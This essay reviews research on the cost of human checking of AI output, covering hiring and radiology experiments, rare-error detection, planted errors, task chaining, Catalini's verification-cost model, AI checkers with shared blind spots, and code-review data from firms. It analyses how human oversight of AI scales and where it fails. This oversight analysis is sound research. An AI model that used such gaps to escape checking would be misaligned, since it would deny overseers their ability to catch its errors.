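Recruiters with the 75% accurate algorithm spent longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate one, followed the algorithm's advice less often, and made more accurate decisions. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence, but not when decisions were scored only as right or wrong. Recruiters with more hiring experience accounted for most of the benefit of the less accurate algorithm.

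Money can explain only part of this, because one group looked harder although neither had a financial reason to. If the bonus rose evenly with accuracy over the 32 applications, one more right answer was worth about 63 cents. A recruiter who caught 80% of the algorithm's errors by spending an extra minute on each application would earn about 7 cents more per application with the better algorithm and 13 cents more with the worse one, but a minute of a recruiter's time cost 67 cents.

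In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the study, Collins (2024) calculated accuracy rates from the study's regression results. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse algorithm and 74.4% with the better one. The better algorithm would have been right 85% of the time on its own, so recruiters who overrode it made accuracy worse on average. Collins concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

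Collins also doubts that the result would replicate. The instructions said the better algorithm had performed "very well" and the worse one "well", so the wording may have mattered more than the accuracy figures. The significant result also only just passed the usual threshold.

I find that Collins's first objection matters more for the cost of checking.

In Lijo's model and the bonus formula, a reviewer never changes a right answer to a wrong one, so checking can only help. Dell'Acqua's recruiters made this mistake often enough to cancel the algorithm's advantage. Hiring may be an unusually bad case, because a CV is weak evidence of mathematical ability, whereas a tax adviser can check a memo against the client's records. The experiment also gives little evidence about rare errors, because even the better algorithm was wrong 15% of the time.

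Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators in which hundreds of radiologists did about as well with an AI tool as without it, although the tool alone beat roughly three-quarters of them. The radiologists responded to the tool's predictions but gave them too little weight, and forgot that these were often based on the same information they had.

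A more recent experiment comes closer to the theory. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people check facts online with the help of AI predictions. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, yet they also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement.

### Missing what rarely appears

Psychologists have studied rare errors for longer than economists have, mostly by asking people to find objects in pictures. Their main finding, called the low-prevalence effect, is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*,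 untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer.

Targets are much rarer in real screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a figure of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and tracked how often their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This fits poorly with the economic models in which a reviewer decides how hard to look, because people don't decide to let their minds wander. A bonus may get reviewers to spend more time at the screen without making them more attentive.

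Rewards seem to help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

If reviewers become less attentive as errors get rarer, both calculations above are too optimistic. In the bonus formula, suppose that the reviewer catches only 60% of errors instead of 80% once the error rate is down to 0.5%. The necessary bonus is then $333 instead of $250. In Lijo's model, suppose that κ doubles to ten minutes as the error rate falls from 10% to 2%. Then q† also doubles, to 1.7%. The work would still go faster with the more accurate model, but twice as many errors would get through, instead of the same number. That direction is worrying, though these numbers are invented, and laboratory searches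 last only a few seconds each, so the effect may not be as large for an adviser reading a memo.

### What the remedies cost

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant errors by making the AI give a wrong answer on a small, random share of outputs, and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. The reviewer can't tell which outputs have planted errors, so has to check every output. The reward for checking then depends on how often the firm plants errors instead of how often the AI makes them. If the firm plants an error in 5% of outputs, the simplified formula gives a bonus of $25 however good the AI becomes. The firm pays it on the 4% of outputs where the reviewer corrects a planted error, which averages $1 per output across all outputs.

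The firm also has to prepare the planted errors, which would add 50 cents per output at $10 apiece. The reviewer spends a twentieth of the working day on them, and the firm must make sure that none reaches a client. Yin and colleagues estimate that their full scheme, which also selects items for human labelling, reaches a given precision with about 80% less money on a survey dataset and about 70% less on a protein dataset. However, those tests use simulated human labellers that follow the paper's own assumptions about effort.

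Experiments with real people have had mixed results in helping them find rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Each student did 250 searches with a target in 10% of them, once without help and once with 50 extra searches that gave feedback. For about half the students, the extra searches all contained a target and were scattered among the real ones. The others did theirs in a single block, with a target in half of them. With the extra searches, both groups found more of the rare real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. They also searched about 8% longer before deciding that nothing was there. Other researchers had earlier tried forcing slower answers or showing people which areas they had missed, but these attempts failed.

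The benefit came with 20% more searches, and it depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. When students looked for two kinds of target, planting examples of one kind did little to help them find the other. A firm that plants wrong figures might therefore train its reviewers to find wrong figures but overlook invented citations. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's own past mistakes, which look natural by definition, but there are few of these when the model rarely errs.

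Airports in many countries already use planted errors, adding images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image, a demanding comparison because the second reader is expensive.

Making inspection easier avoids the deception. Cachon told Wharton that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. Halving the effort of a check halves the bonus needed, from $250 to $125 at an error rate of 0.5%. In Lijo's model, halving κ also halves the number of escaped errors. The cost of making checks easier is mostly fixed, since somebody has to build the interface or the tool that links each figure to its source, so it suits firms that check a lot of similar work.

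The last option is to stop checking the safe cases. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy in their experiment was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give the uncertain ones to people, who also saw its prediction. Almost all the benefit came from dividing up the cases rather than from showing people the prediction. Researchers have tested similar sorting in breast screening.

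Sorting also makes the reviewer's attention cheaper, because errors are more common in the remaining cases. If 1,000 outputs contain five errors, and four of them are among the 100 outputs the AI is least sure about, the error rate in that group is 4% and the necessary bonus falls from $250 to about $31. Reviewing only those 100 saves $900 of effort and lets through 0.8 more errors on average, which is worth it if an escaped error costs less than $1,125. This depends on the AI being least sure about the outputs most likely to be wrong. If the five errors were spread evenly, 4.5 of them would be among the 900 unread outputs. Knowledge at Wharton accordingly recommends systems with predictable strengths and weaknesses over uniformly reliable ones.

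## Two models of production in which checking is the scarce input

In the calculations so far, each output gets its own check. But most paid work is a sequence of steps, and a firm can choose where in the sequence a person checks the AI's work. In one 2026 model of that choice, a single check can cover more work as AI gets more reliable. Another 2026 model covers the whole economy and predicts that a shortage of people who can check will limit growth. Neither model includes the extra pay that may be needed to keep a reviewer alert when errors are rare.

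### One check at the end of a chain

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. In a manual step, the data scientist works without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the result. In an automated step, the AI's result passes unchecked into another AI step. If AI fetches the data, runs the analysis and drafts the report, and the data scientist checks only the report, those three steps form a chain in which the first two are automated and the last is augmented.

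Let t be the minutes a person needs to prompt the AI and check one attempt, and let q be the chance that the AI gets a step right. (In the previous section, q was the error rate.) The person repeats the request until the result is right, which takes 1/q attempts on average, so one augmented step takes t/q minutes. A chain succeeds only if every step in it succeeds. If the steps fail independently, the expected time for the chain is

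t/∏q

where t is the time for the last step and ∏q is the product of all the steps' chances of success. Verification is therefore a fixed cost of the chain. An extra step doesn't add another check, but it does make each attempt more likely to fail.

Suppose a workflow has three steps that each need 10 minutes of human time.

| Chance that AI gets a step right | Three separate checks (30/q) | One check at the end (10/q³) |
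|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 min | 80 min |
| 0.58 | 52 min | 52 min |
| 0.9 | 33 min | 14 min |
| 0.99 | 30 min | 10 min |

When the AI is unreliable, checking each step separately is better because it catches a failure before the AI builds on it. Above about 58% reliability, chaining the steps is faster.

More reliable AI also makes longer chains worthwhile. If all the steps are alike, human time per step is lowest when the chain has about 1/ln(1/q) steps, which is nine or ten at q = 0.9 and about 100 at q = 0.99. Between these two values of q, human time per step falls from 2.9 minutes to 16 seconds, because each ten-minute check covers about ten times as many steps.

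Chaining can even make it worthwhile to give AI a step that it does badly. Demirer and colleagues give this example, with the times read here as minutes:

| Step | Time by hand | Time per AI attempt | Chance of success | Expected time with AI, checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If the steps are done separately, the first two are faster by hand and the third is faster with AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Chaining all three with AI takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. Although the AI fails at the second step seven times in ten, doing that step by hand would break the chain, and the first step would then take 25 minutes on its own.

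The order of the steps matters too. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the firm does best to use no AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two easier steps come one after the other, a single check can cover both, and the work takes about 24 minutes.

Gains from better AI can therefore come in jumps. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps, where succeeding at the hard one is as difficult for the AI as succeeding at the easy one eleven times in a row. As the AI's chance of success on the easy step rises from 50% to 92%, the total time falls only from 14 minutes to 10.3, because the firm still does the hard step by hand. Just above 92%, it becomes worthwhile to chain the two steps, and by 95% the total time falls to 7.4 minutes.

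### If the final check takes longer or misses more

These results depend on the final check taking the same time however long the chain is. Demirer and colleagues argue that a report takes the same effort to check whether the AI also ran the analysis or only wrote it up. This seems doubtful for a reviewer who has to stand behind the numbers. In a footnote, Demirer and colleagues allow for checking time that grows with the chain, and note that chaining is still worthwhile if the increase is small enough. In the three-step example at q = 0.9, each of the two earlier steps could add about seven minutes to the final check before the chain lost its advantage. If the final check took the full 30 minutes for three steps, the chain would need 41 minutes, compared with 33 for separate checks.

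The model also has no escaped errors, because the person always recognises a right result. If each check instead catches 90% of faulty results, about 3.3% of finished jobs contain a fault with three separate checks and 3.6% with one check at the end, so chaining barely raises the fault rate. But a mistake in fetching the data may be hard to spot in a polished report. If the final check catches only 60% of faulty results, 12.9% of finished jobs contain a fault, and the expected time falls to 12 minutes because the reviewer sends fewer attempts back.

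### Whether AI steps cluster in real work

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI could do, which steps people already used it for, and the order of the steps. They started with O\*NET, a US database that splits more than 850 occupations into roughly 18,000 tasks. To identify what AI could do, they used an earlier study in which human raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. To identify what people already used AI for, they used the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with the chatbot Claude to O\*NET tasks. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to order them.

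They also used 525 business processes, such as procurement and order management, from the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC). Practitioners had listed the 13,482 steps in order, so the order did not depend on a language model's guess. The steps had no data on AI use, so they gave each one the labels of the most similar O\*NET task. Because the match was poor, only 4% of APQC steps count as done with AI, compared with 13% of O\*NET tasks.

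The first prediction was that steps done with AI come in runs. The average run was 1.45 steps in O\*NET and 1.16 in the APQC data, both longer than when the researchers shuffled the steps at random. The runs were still short, since an average of 1.45 means that at least 55% of the runs in O\*NET were a single step.

The second was that people are more likely to use AI for a step when they also use it for neighbouring steps. Demirer and colleagues compared similar activities in different occupations, using only O\*NET. After they accounted for the occupational group or the type of activity, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if an adjacent task was too. AI use on tasks two places away showed no clear association.

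The third was that, for a given share of AI-suitable steps, scattering those steps reduces AI use. The APQC data support this: AI use is 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of scatter. In O\*NET the estimates are close to zero and not statistically significant. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the APQC data recording step order better. That is reasonable, but the APQC data also have weaker labels.

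The researchers describe all three results as associations, not causal effects. A bigger limitation for studying the cost of checking is that the data don't show whether anyone checked the AI's output. Someone who uses Claude for two neighbouring tasks may check both or neither. AI use may also cluster because neighbouring tasks resemble each other, such as summarising a document and then writing a letter about it, although the comparison of similar activities rules out some of this. The tests therefore support the idea that AI use clusters, but not yet the explanation that it clusters to save on checking.

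### A whole economy short of checkers

Catalini and colleagues apply a cost comparison to every task in an economy. A task goes to AI when the cost to automate it falls below the human wage, and that cost keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Whether anyone can afford to check the result depends on the cost to verify:

c = w(S) × t/S

- S is the checker's experience.
- w(S) is the wage that someone with that much experience commands.
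- t is the feedback delay, the time until it becomes clear whether the result was good. It is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running, and years for a venture capital investment.

Suppose the delay is ten hours and a new adviser, with S = 1, earns $60 an hour. The cost to verify is $600. For an adviser with four times the experience, it is $300 if the wage is $120 an hour, but $1,200 if the wage is $480. Catalini and colleagues think wages at the top may well rise faster than experience, which would make the most experienced checkers the most expensive to use.

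This cost depends on how long it takes for the outcome to be known, rather than on review time multiplied by a wage. A venture capitalist might review an investment in an afternoon, but the formula counts the years until it succeeds or fails, on the grounds that the reviewer is answerable for it all that time. The result can't be compared with GDPval's $86 per review, which covers only the minutes an expert spent reviewing.

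A task is affordable to check if verifying it costs less than a budget, B, the amount someone is willing to pay for safety. The two comparisons divide all tasks into four zones. The numbers in this table are invented, and the last column assumes that computing power has grown until AI is cheaper than people at everything.

| Zone | Is AI cheaper than a person? | Is a check affordable? | Tasks now, out of 100 | Tasks later |
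|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 35 | 50 |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 25 | 50 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 15 | 0 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 25 | 0 |

The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks in the safe industrial zone, which rises from 35% to 50%. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI does more cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. It grows from 10 percentage points (60 − 50) to 50. The gap can understate the danger because it also subtracts artisan tasks, which people can afford to check but AI can't yet do cheaply. At the start, 25 tasks are in the runaway risk zone, but the gap is only 10 points.

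Firms use AI in the runaway risk zone when they expect other people to bear much of the damage. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to hire expert checkers mainly where the law makes failure expensive, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Stricter liability would raise B and move tasks into the safe zone. They also expect firms to check samples of the work rather than all of it, and they expect the best experts to gather in a few companies rich enough to insure the results.

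### Fewer juniors now, fewer checkers later

Experience comes from doing the work, and junior employees have traditionally gained it on routine tasks. If AI takes over those tasks, fewer people learn enough to check the AI later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In the simpler version of their model, experience changes each year by

practical work + simulated practice − d × S

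where d is the rate at which experience fades or leaves with retiring staff. The stock settles at (practical work + simulated practice)/d. If people spend 0.4 of their time on practical work and 0.1 on simulated practice, and d is 0.1, the stock settles at 5. If AI then halves the practical work, it settles at 3, and the cost to verify rises by two-thirds at an unchanged wage.

The shortage would develop slowly. In this example, experience is still 4.2 after five years, and the cost to verify has risen by only 19%. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately, but the cost comes years later and falls partly on other firms that would have hired those people.

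Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors as evidence that the process has begun. The study found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, concentrated where AI mostly replaces work rather than assisting with it. However, the study measured jobs, and nobody has yet shown that the supply of competent checkers has shrunk.

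The equation also leaves out what people learn by checking. It assumes that a junior who spends all day finding mistakes in AI memos learns nothing, which seems too pessimistic, though checking probably teaches less than writing the memos. Simulated practice could fill some of the gap. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release on the research, suggests that practising with AI could compress years of experience into months. In the example, raising simulated practice from 0.1 to 0.3 of people's time would restore the original stock, but somebody would have to pay for those hours.

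Experienced checkers may also speed up their own replacement, because their corrections become training data that makes the next model better at the same task. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse".

In Demirer and colleagues' model, by contrast, a worker at the end of a chain of steps needs only the skill to check the last one, and nobody needs the skills for the automated steps. A firm might therefore hire a less skilled person to check the work than it once hired to do it. If that is right, losing some practical experience would matter much less. Which model is more accurate probably depends on the task, since it takes little training to see that a program crashes but a lot to see that a tax position would be rejected in an audit.

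### Results and assumptions

Catalini and colleagues prove that, as computing power grows, AI eventually becomes cheaper than people at every task, while the share of tasks people can check stays limited by experience. This follows directly from their model, in which computing power lowers the cost to automate but doesn't appear in the cost to verify. The training result follows from the assumptions that AI displaces practical work and that only practice builds experience. The proofs are sound, but they don't show that the two costs actually behave this way.

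None of the parameters come from data. The core model takes the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given. Catalini and colleagues describe their later extensions as sketches and leave the full treatment to a future version. Readers therefore can't tell from the model whether the runaway risk zone contains 2% or 50% of tasks, or how fast it is growing.

The formula also conflicts with the training argument if wages rise faster than experience, because checking then becomes cheaper as experience declines. The two are consistent only if a shortage of experts raises the wage for any given level of experience. This is plausible, but the core model holds the wage fixed.

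The core equations also leave out the amount of work to be checked. Catalini and colleagues stress that someone who can judge one AI agent's output can't do the same for a hundred agents at once. Yet in their equations, the verifiable share of work depends only on the cost of checking each kind of task. Once checking tax memos is affordable, all of them count as verified, whether there are ten or a million. Human oversight is a separate input to production, so extra AI work brings diminishing returns. For example, if the two inputs have equal weight, a hundred times as much verified AI work with the same oversight gives ten times as much effective labour. This slows growth but doesn't impose the strict cap on economic value that Catalini and colleagues describe.

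The model also gives no value to unchecked work, even when it is sound. Suppose AI does 100 units of work, people can verify 60, and 90% of the rest matches what people wanted. The model counts 60 units as production and 4 as harm, and ignores the remaining 36. At the accounting firm, 90 good memos out of 100 would be worthless because no adviser had read them. Harm grows in proportion to the amount of AI work, while production grows more slowly. With everything else fixed, harm will therefore always exceed production once there is enough AI work, so the paper's warning about a "hollow economy" follows partly from how it counts the two.

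Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution rather than verification once a machine can do it, as when software automatically tests a piece of code. Suppose an adviser spends 20 minutes of each half-hour review comparing figures with the client's records and ten minutes judging whether a deduction is defensible. If software takes over the comparison, the firm's bill for the adviser's time falls from $30 to $10. But under the paper's definition, the comparison now counts as execution, and only the ten minutes of judgment count as verification.

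The claim that verification needs scarce human time is then partly true by definition, and a fall in firms' review bills could not refute it. Researchers can test how much checking is left for people once machines do all the checking they can, and whether that amount grows or shrinks as AI does more. They could do this by timing each part of a review before and after a firm automates some of the parts.

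### Using AI to check AI

Catalini and colleagues also model their worry about shared blind spots. In the model, when a firm relies on AI checkers, more of its work passes checks and it uses AI more widely, while hidden errors accumulate.

In the model, AI systems drift away from what people want at a rate that depends on the measurability gap, and AI checking multiplies this drift by a "correlation penalty". Catalini and colleagues assume that the penalty is much greater than one but don't estimate it, although its size determines whether AI checking makes drift worse. If AI checks really narrowed the gap to a tenth of its size, the penalty would have to be more than ten before drift got worse. Catalini and colleagues reply, in effect, that the gap only appears to narrow. Whether that is true again depends on how many mistakes the checker shares with the AI it is checking.

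If two AI checkers each catch 70% of errors, together they catch 91% when their misses are independent and 70% when their misses are identical. With a correlation of 0.27, the figure for pairs of reviewers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, they catch about 85%. But the correlation that matters most here is between the mistakes a model makes and the mistakes a similar model overlooks, and that could be much higher.

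Catalini and colleagues supply part of the strongest reply to this objection by identifying domains of "easy verification", such as mathematical proofs, where checking an answer takes far less work than understanding how the AI reached it. A program that checks formal proofs doesn't share a language model's blind spots. Even in other domains, the alternative to an AI check is often no check, because the runaway risk zone consists of tasks that are too expensive for people to check. If AI gets 10% of outputs wrong and a machine check catches 70% of those errors, escaped errors fall from ten per hundred outputs to three. The firm would have to produce more than three times as much before more errors escaped in total than without the check. False confidence could lead a firm to do that, so the objection is a reason to limit how much the firm relies on AI checks, but not to avoid them.

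### Judgement, weak links and staffing

Other economists treat judgement, the ability to recognise what is worth starting or improving, as the scarce input. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models AI and other cognitive tools as replacing skill at carrying out work but always increasing the value of judgement. Catalini and colleagues respond that AI agents will increasingly learn to spot opportunities too, and that checking will remain scarce for longer. If judgement is scarce, a firm should look for people with good ideas about what to do, and if checking is scarce, for people who can tell whether the AI did the work properly.

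Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), treat the quality of a product as the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, so one weak task lowers the quality of the whole. If writing and calculation each have a quality of 0.9 and checking has 0.6, the product's quality is 0.49. If AI raises the first two to 1, the product's quality rises to 0.6. If the worker then uses the saved time to raise the quality of checking to 0.8, the product's quality rises to 0.8 too. Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' income because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. This is a more hopeful version of the weak-link argument, but it works only if the firm lets the worker spend the saved time on checking instead of asking for more output.

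A firm also has to decide how many people to employ for a given amount of AI. Montes de Oca (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity*, models a software company that divides a fixed budget between engineers and AI tokens. Output is proportional to

N^(α+β) × T^β × e^(−λT)

where N is the number of engineers and T is the number of tokens each one uses in a month. The exponents α and β set how strongly output responds to people and tokens. The last factor represents review overload: as T grows, engineers spend more of their time checking what the AI has written, at a rate set by λ.

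For a given number of engineers, output peaks when T, the number of tokens used per engineer per month, equals β/λ. With Montes de Oca's illustrative values, β = 0.4 and λ = 0.008 per million tokens, the peak is at 50 million tokens. Doubling use from 25 million to 50 million raises output by only 8%, and doubling it again reduces output by 12%. Beyond the peak, using more AI lowers output, so it would not be worthwhile even if tokens were free.

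Because tokens cost money, the best amount to use is below the peak, by a margin that depends on their price. If an engineer costs $15,000 a month, α is 0.6 and usage is predictable, the formula gives about 46 million tokens at $10 per million, and 18 million at the $300 per million that Montes de Oca uses for illustration. Claude Fable 5.2 costs at most $40 per million. At ordinary prices, the engineers' capacity to review therefore limits the use of AI far more than the token bill does.

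Unpredictable token bills change how many engineers a company hires and how many tokens it gives each of them. In Montes de Oca's model, the company keeps enough cash in reserve that it overspends in no more than 5% of months. The effect depends on how the spread in token use changes with planned use, which usage records could show. If the spread is the same whatever the planned average, each new engineer adds to the reserve, so the company hires fewer engineers and gives each of them more tokens. If the spread grows in proportion to planned use, the company cuts tokens per engineer and keeps headcount nearly the same.

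Montes de Oca compares the parameters with published figures but doesn't estimate them. All engineers in the model are identical, and there are no specialist reviewers. The overload term depends on tokens used rather than on output that somebody has to read. An AI agent that runs a long chain of steps might use millions of tokens and leave a person one result to check, in which case λ would fall as chains got longer. To estimate λ, a company would need to record both token use and review time. Software firms already log much of what happens in code review.

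## Software: reviewing code that AI wrote

A pull request is a proposed change to a program's shared code. In code review, one or more of the author's colleagues read the change, comment, and either approve it or ask for revisions. Software offers the best data on checking because systems such as GitHub record when the author submits each change, when reviewers comment, and when somebody approves and merges it (adds it to the shared code). Researchers can therefore follow review at hundreds of firms without asking anyone to remember how long it took.

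A time stamp records only when a reviewer clicked. If a reviewer comments on a change at ten in the morning and approves it at nine the next day, the log shows 23 hours, but the reviewer may have spent only fifteen minutes reading. Reports on AI and code review often don't distinguish between how long a change waits, how long somebody reads it, and whether anybody reads it at all.

### Why the stopwatch stopped working

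METR used a more direct method in the trial that Lijo re-analysed, which was published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did real tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but this result reflects the tools of early 2025, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

METR kept running trials, but in February 2026 it reported that the method no longer gave a reliable estimate. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. This made AI look less useful than it was. Timing tasks had also become harder, because a developer could run several agents at once and do something else in the meantime. Company logs avoid the first problem, since nobody has to give up AI.

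### What changed when firms adopted coding agents

The largest study of such logs is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. It uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records cover coding activity, calendars, use of AI tools, and tasks in Jira, a system where teams log work and mark it as finished. The November 2026 revision covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to a German podcast episode, *Produktivität mit KI* (Software Architektur im Stream, 2026), and a software writer's summary, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

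Chen and Stratton estimate the effect of AI by comparing firms that adopted it early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. Suppose two firms each produce 100 pull requests a week. One adopts agents in January and reaches 130 by June, while the other hasn't adopted them yet and reaches 110. Chen and Stratton would attribute 20 of the first firm's 30 extra weekly pull requests to the agents, because the second firm's growth suggests that the other ten would have come anyway.

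This works only if the two firms would otherwise have grown at similar rates. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. That is plausible, though a firm that speeds up its procurement of agents may be making other changes too. The estimates also average over engineers who use the agents and colleagues who don't, so the effect on users is probably larger.

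The results moved a good deal between the August version of the paper and the November revision, whose figures here come from Woodruff's summary.

| Change after a firm adopts AI agents | August 2026 version | November 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues (finished work) | No significant rise, and no more than 12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |
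| Time from submission to approval | Longer | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | More | +38.6% |

The November estimate for finished work is higher than the August version's highest estimate. The November data run to August 2026 instead of March, so better agents may explain some of the difference.

Cross (2026) reports in a news article, *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents*, that review time rose 49%, and cites the November revision as the source. But the 49% probably comes from an earlier draft, because the article's other figures, 30% more code and 23% more pull requests, match the August version. The 49% is also for the time from pull request to merge, which includes any delay after approval. Cross adds that formal requests for changes nearly doubled, from 13%.

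After adoption, coding labour fell by 22.7%, review labour rose by 43.4%, and the number of finished issues rose by 13.7%. Per issue, that is about 32% less coding labour and 26% more review labour. A team that used to spend 100 hours a week coding and 30 reviewing would now spend about 77 and 43. Its total labour per issue would fall by 19%, while the share that goes to review would rise from 23% to 36%. These per-issue figures assume that the borderline gain in output is real.

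Code quality doesn't seem to have fallen. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, which Woodruff takes as a sign that reviewers are catching the extra faults and sending them back. Woodruff cautions that bug reports are a poor measure of outages, and that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

Hiring more reviewers may not help much. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, whereas reviewers picked at random would have known it only 17.2% of the time. A new employee therefore adds little review capacity until they have learned part of the system.

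### Why so little of the extra code reaches users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, find the same gap in other data. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage didn't rise at all. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula economists use for this, with equal weights on the two inputs, output is

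Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work AI does, H is the work people do, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by only 21%. Even unlimited AI work raises it by no more than 26% if people do no more than before. A 44% rise in A, the increase in lines of code in the November revision, gives 14% more output. That is very close to the 13.7% that Chen and Stratton found, although the equal weights are invented, so the match may be luck.

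Chen and Stratton's own model gives a less severe limit because it allows review to improve. In their simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. The exact figures in a five-year forecast deserve little trust, but the forecast shows how much a firm might gain from faster review, and how much pressure managers may feel to make review look faster than it is.

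### What the sellers report

Companies that sell tools to software teams publish bigger numbers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which tracked more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and had 9% more bugs. Their review time rose by 91%, and their average pull request grew by 154%. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), a newsletter from the analytics company DX, reports that the median pull request grew by 64%.

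These figures are weaker evidence than Chen and Stratton's. Teams that adopt AI eagerly may already have been speeding up, and comparing teams by level of use can't separate that trend from the effect of AI. Each vendor also chooses which customers to include, which definitions to use and which results to publish, and it usually sells a product meant to fix the problem. Chen and Stratton's data also come from a vendor, Jellyfish, but they designed the analysis themselves, and Jellyfish reviewed the manuscript only to protect proprietary information. The vendors are probably right that review has slowed down, but their percentages are best treated as rough.

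### Waiting, reading and skipping

LinearB, another analytics company, separates pickup time (how long a pull request waits before someone starts reviewing it) from review time. Chen and Stratton split their November results in a similar way. The wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9% and active review by 58.5%.

"Active" time probably includes periods when nobody was reading. If reading time per pull request had risen by 58.5%, the 35.7% increase in pull requests would have more than doubled total reading time (1.357 × 1.585 = 2.15). Review labour rose by only 43.4%, or about 6% per pull request. These are separate estimates and may not fit together exactly, but the most likely explanation is that changes now go back and forth more often, and the time the author spends revising them is counted as active. Pricing the 58.5% increase at a reviewer's wage would therefore greatly overstate the cost.

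A hypothetical example shows how the costs differ. Before using agents, a team submitted 100 changes a week. A reviewer costing $90 an hour spent 20 minutes on each, so review cost $30 per change. With agents, the team submits 136 changes a week. One change in 20 has a fault, reviewers catch 60% of the faults, and each fault they miss costs $2,000 later. The calculation leaves out the cost of repairing the faults that reviewers catch.

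| What the team does | Weekly review bill | Weekly damage from escaped errors | Changes shipped | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all 136 | $4,080 | $5,440 | 136 | 0 |
| Reads 100 and leaves 36 waiting | $3,000 | $4,000 | 100 | 36 |
| Reads 100 and merges 36 unread | $3,000 | $7,600 | 136 | 0 |

Reading everything costs wages, and the cost shows up in the review bill straight away.

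Waiting adds nothing to that bill, but it delays the firm's features, and after ten weeks 360 changes are in the queue. Waits can also grow much faster than the workload. In the simplest queueing model, a change waits about as long as one review takes when the reviewer is busy half the time, and four times as long when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. A firm can shorten the queue by employing enough reviewers that they are sometimes idle, but it then spends more on wages.

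Merging changes unread saves $1,080 on review but causes $2,160 of extra damage. To a manager who sees only the review bill and the number of changes shipped, it still looks like the best of the three options, because the damage turns up weeks later as bug fixes, outages or complaints, often in someone else's budget.

### Bigger changes and tired reviewers

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines in each change merged by a person rose by 105.9% over a year. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents account for more than 80% of that growth. Together, these increases mean roughly three times as many lines per developer, so reviewers who read every line at their old speed would need about three times as many hours. They evidently don't have that time, since a falling share of changes gets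 a review within 24 hours and some large groups have thousands waiting.

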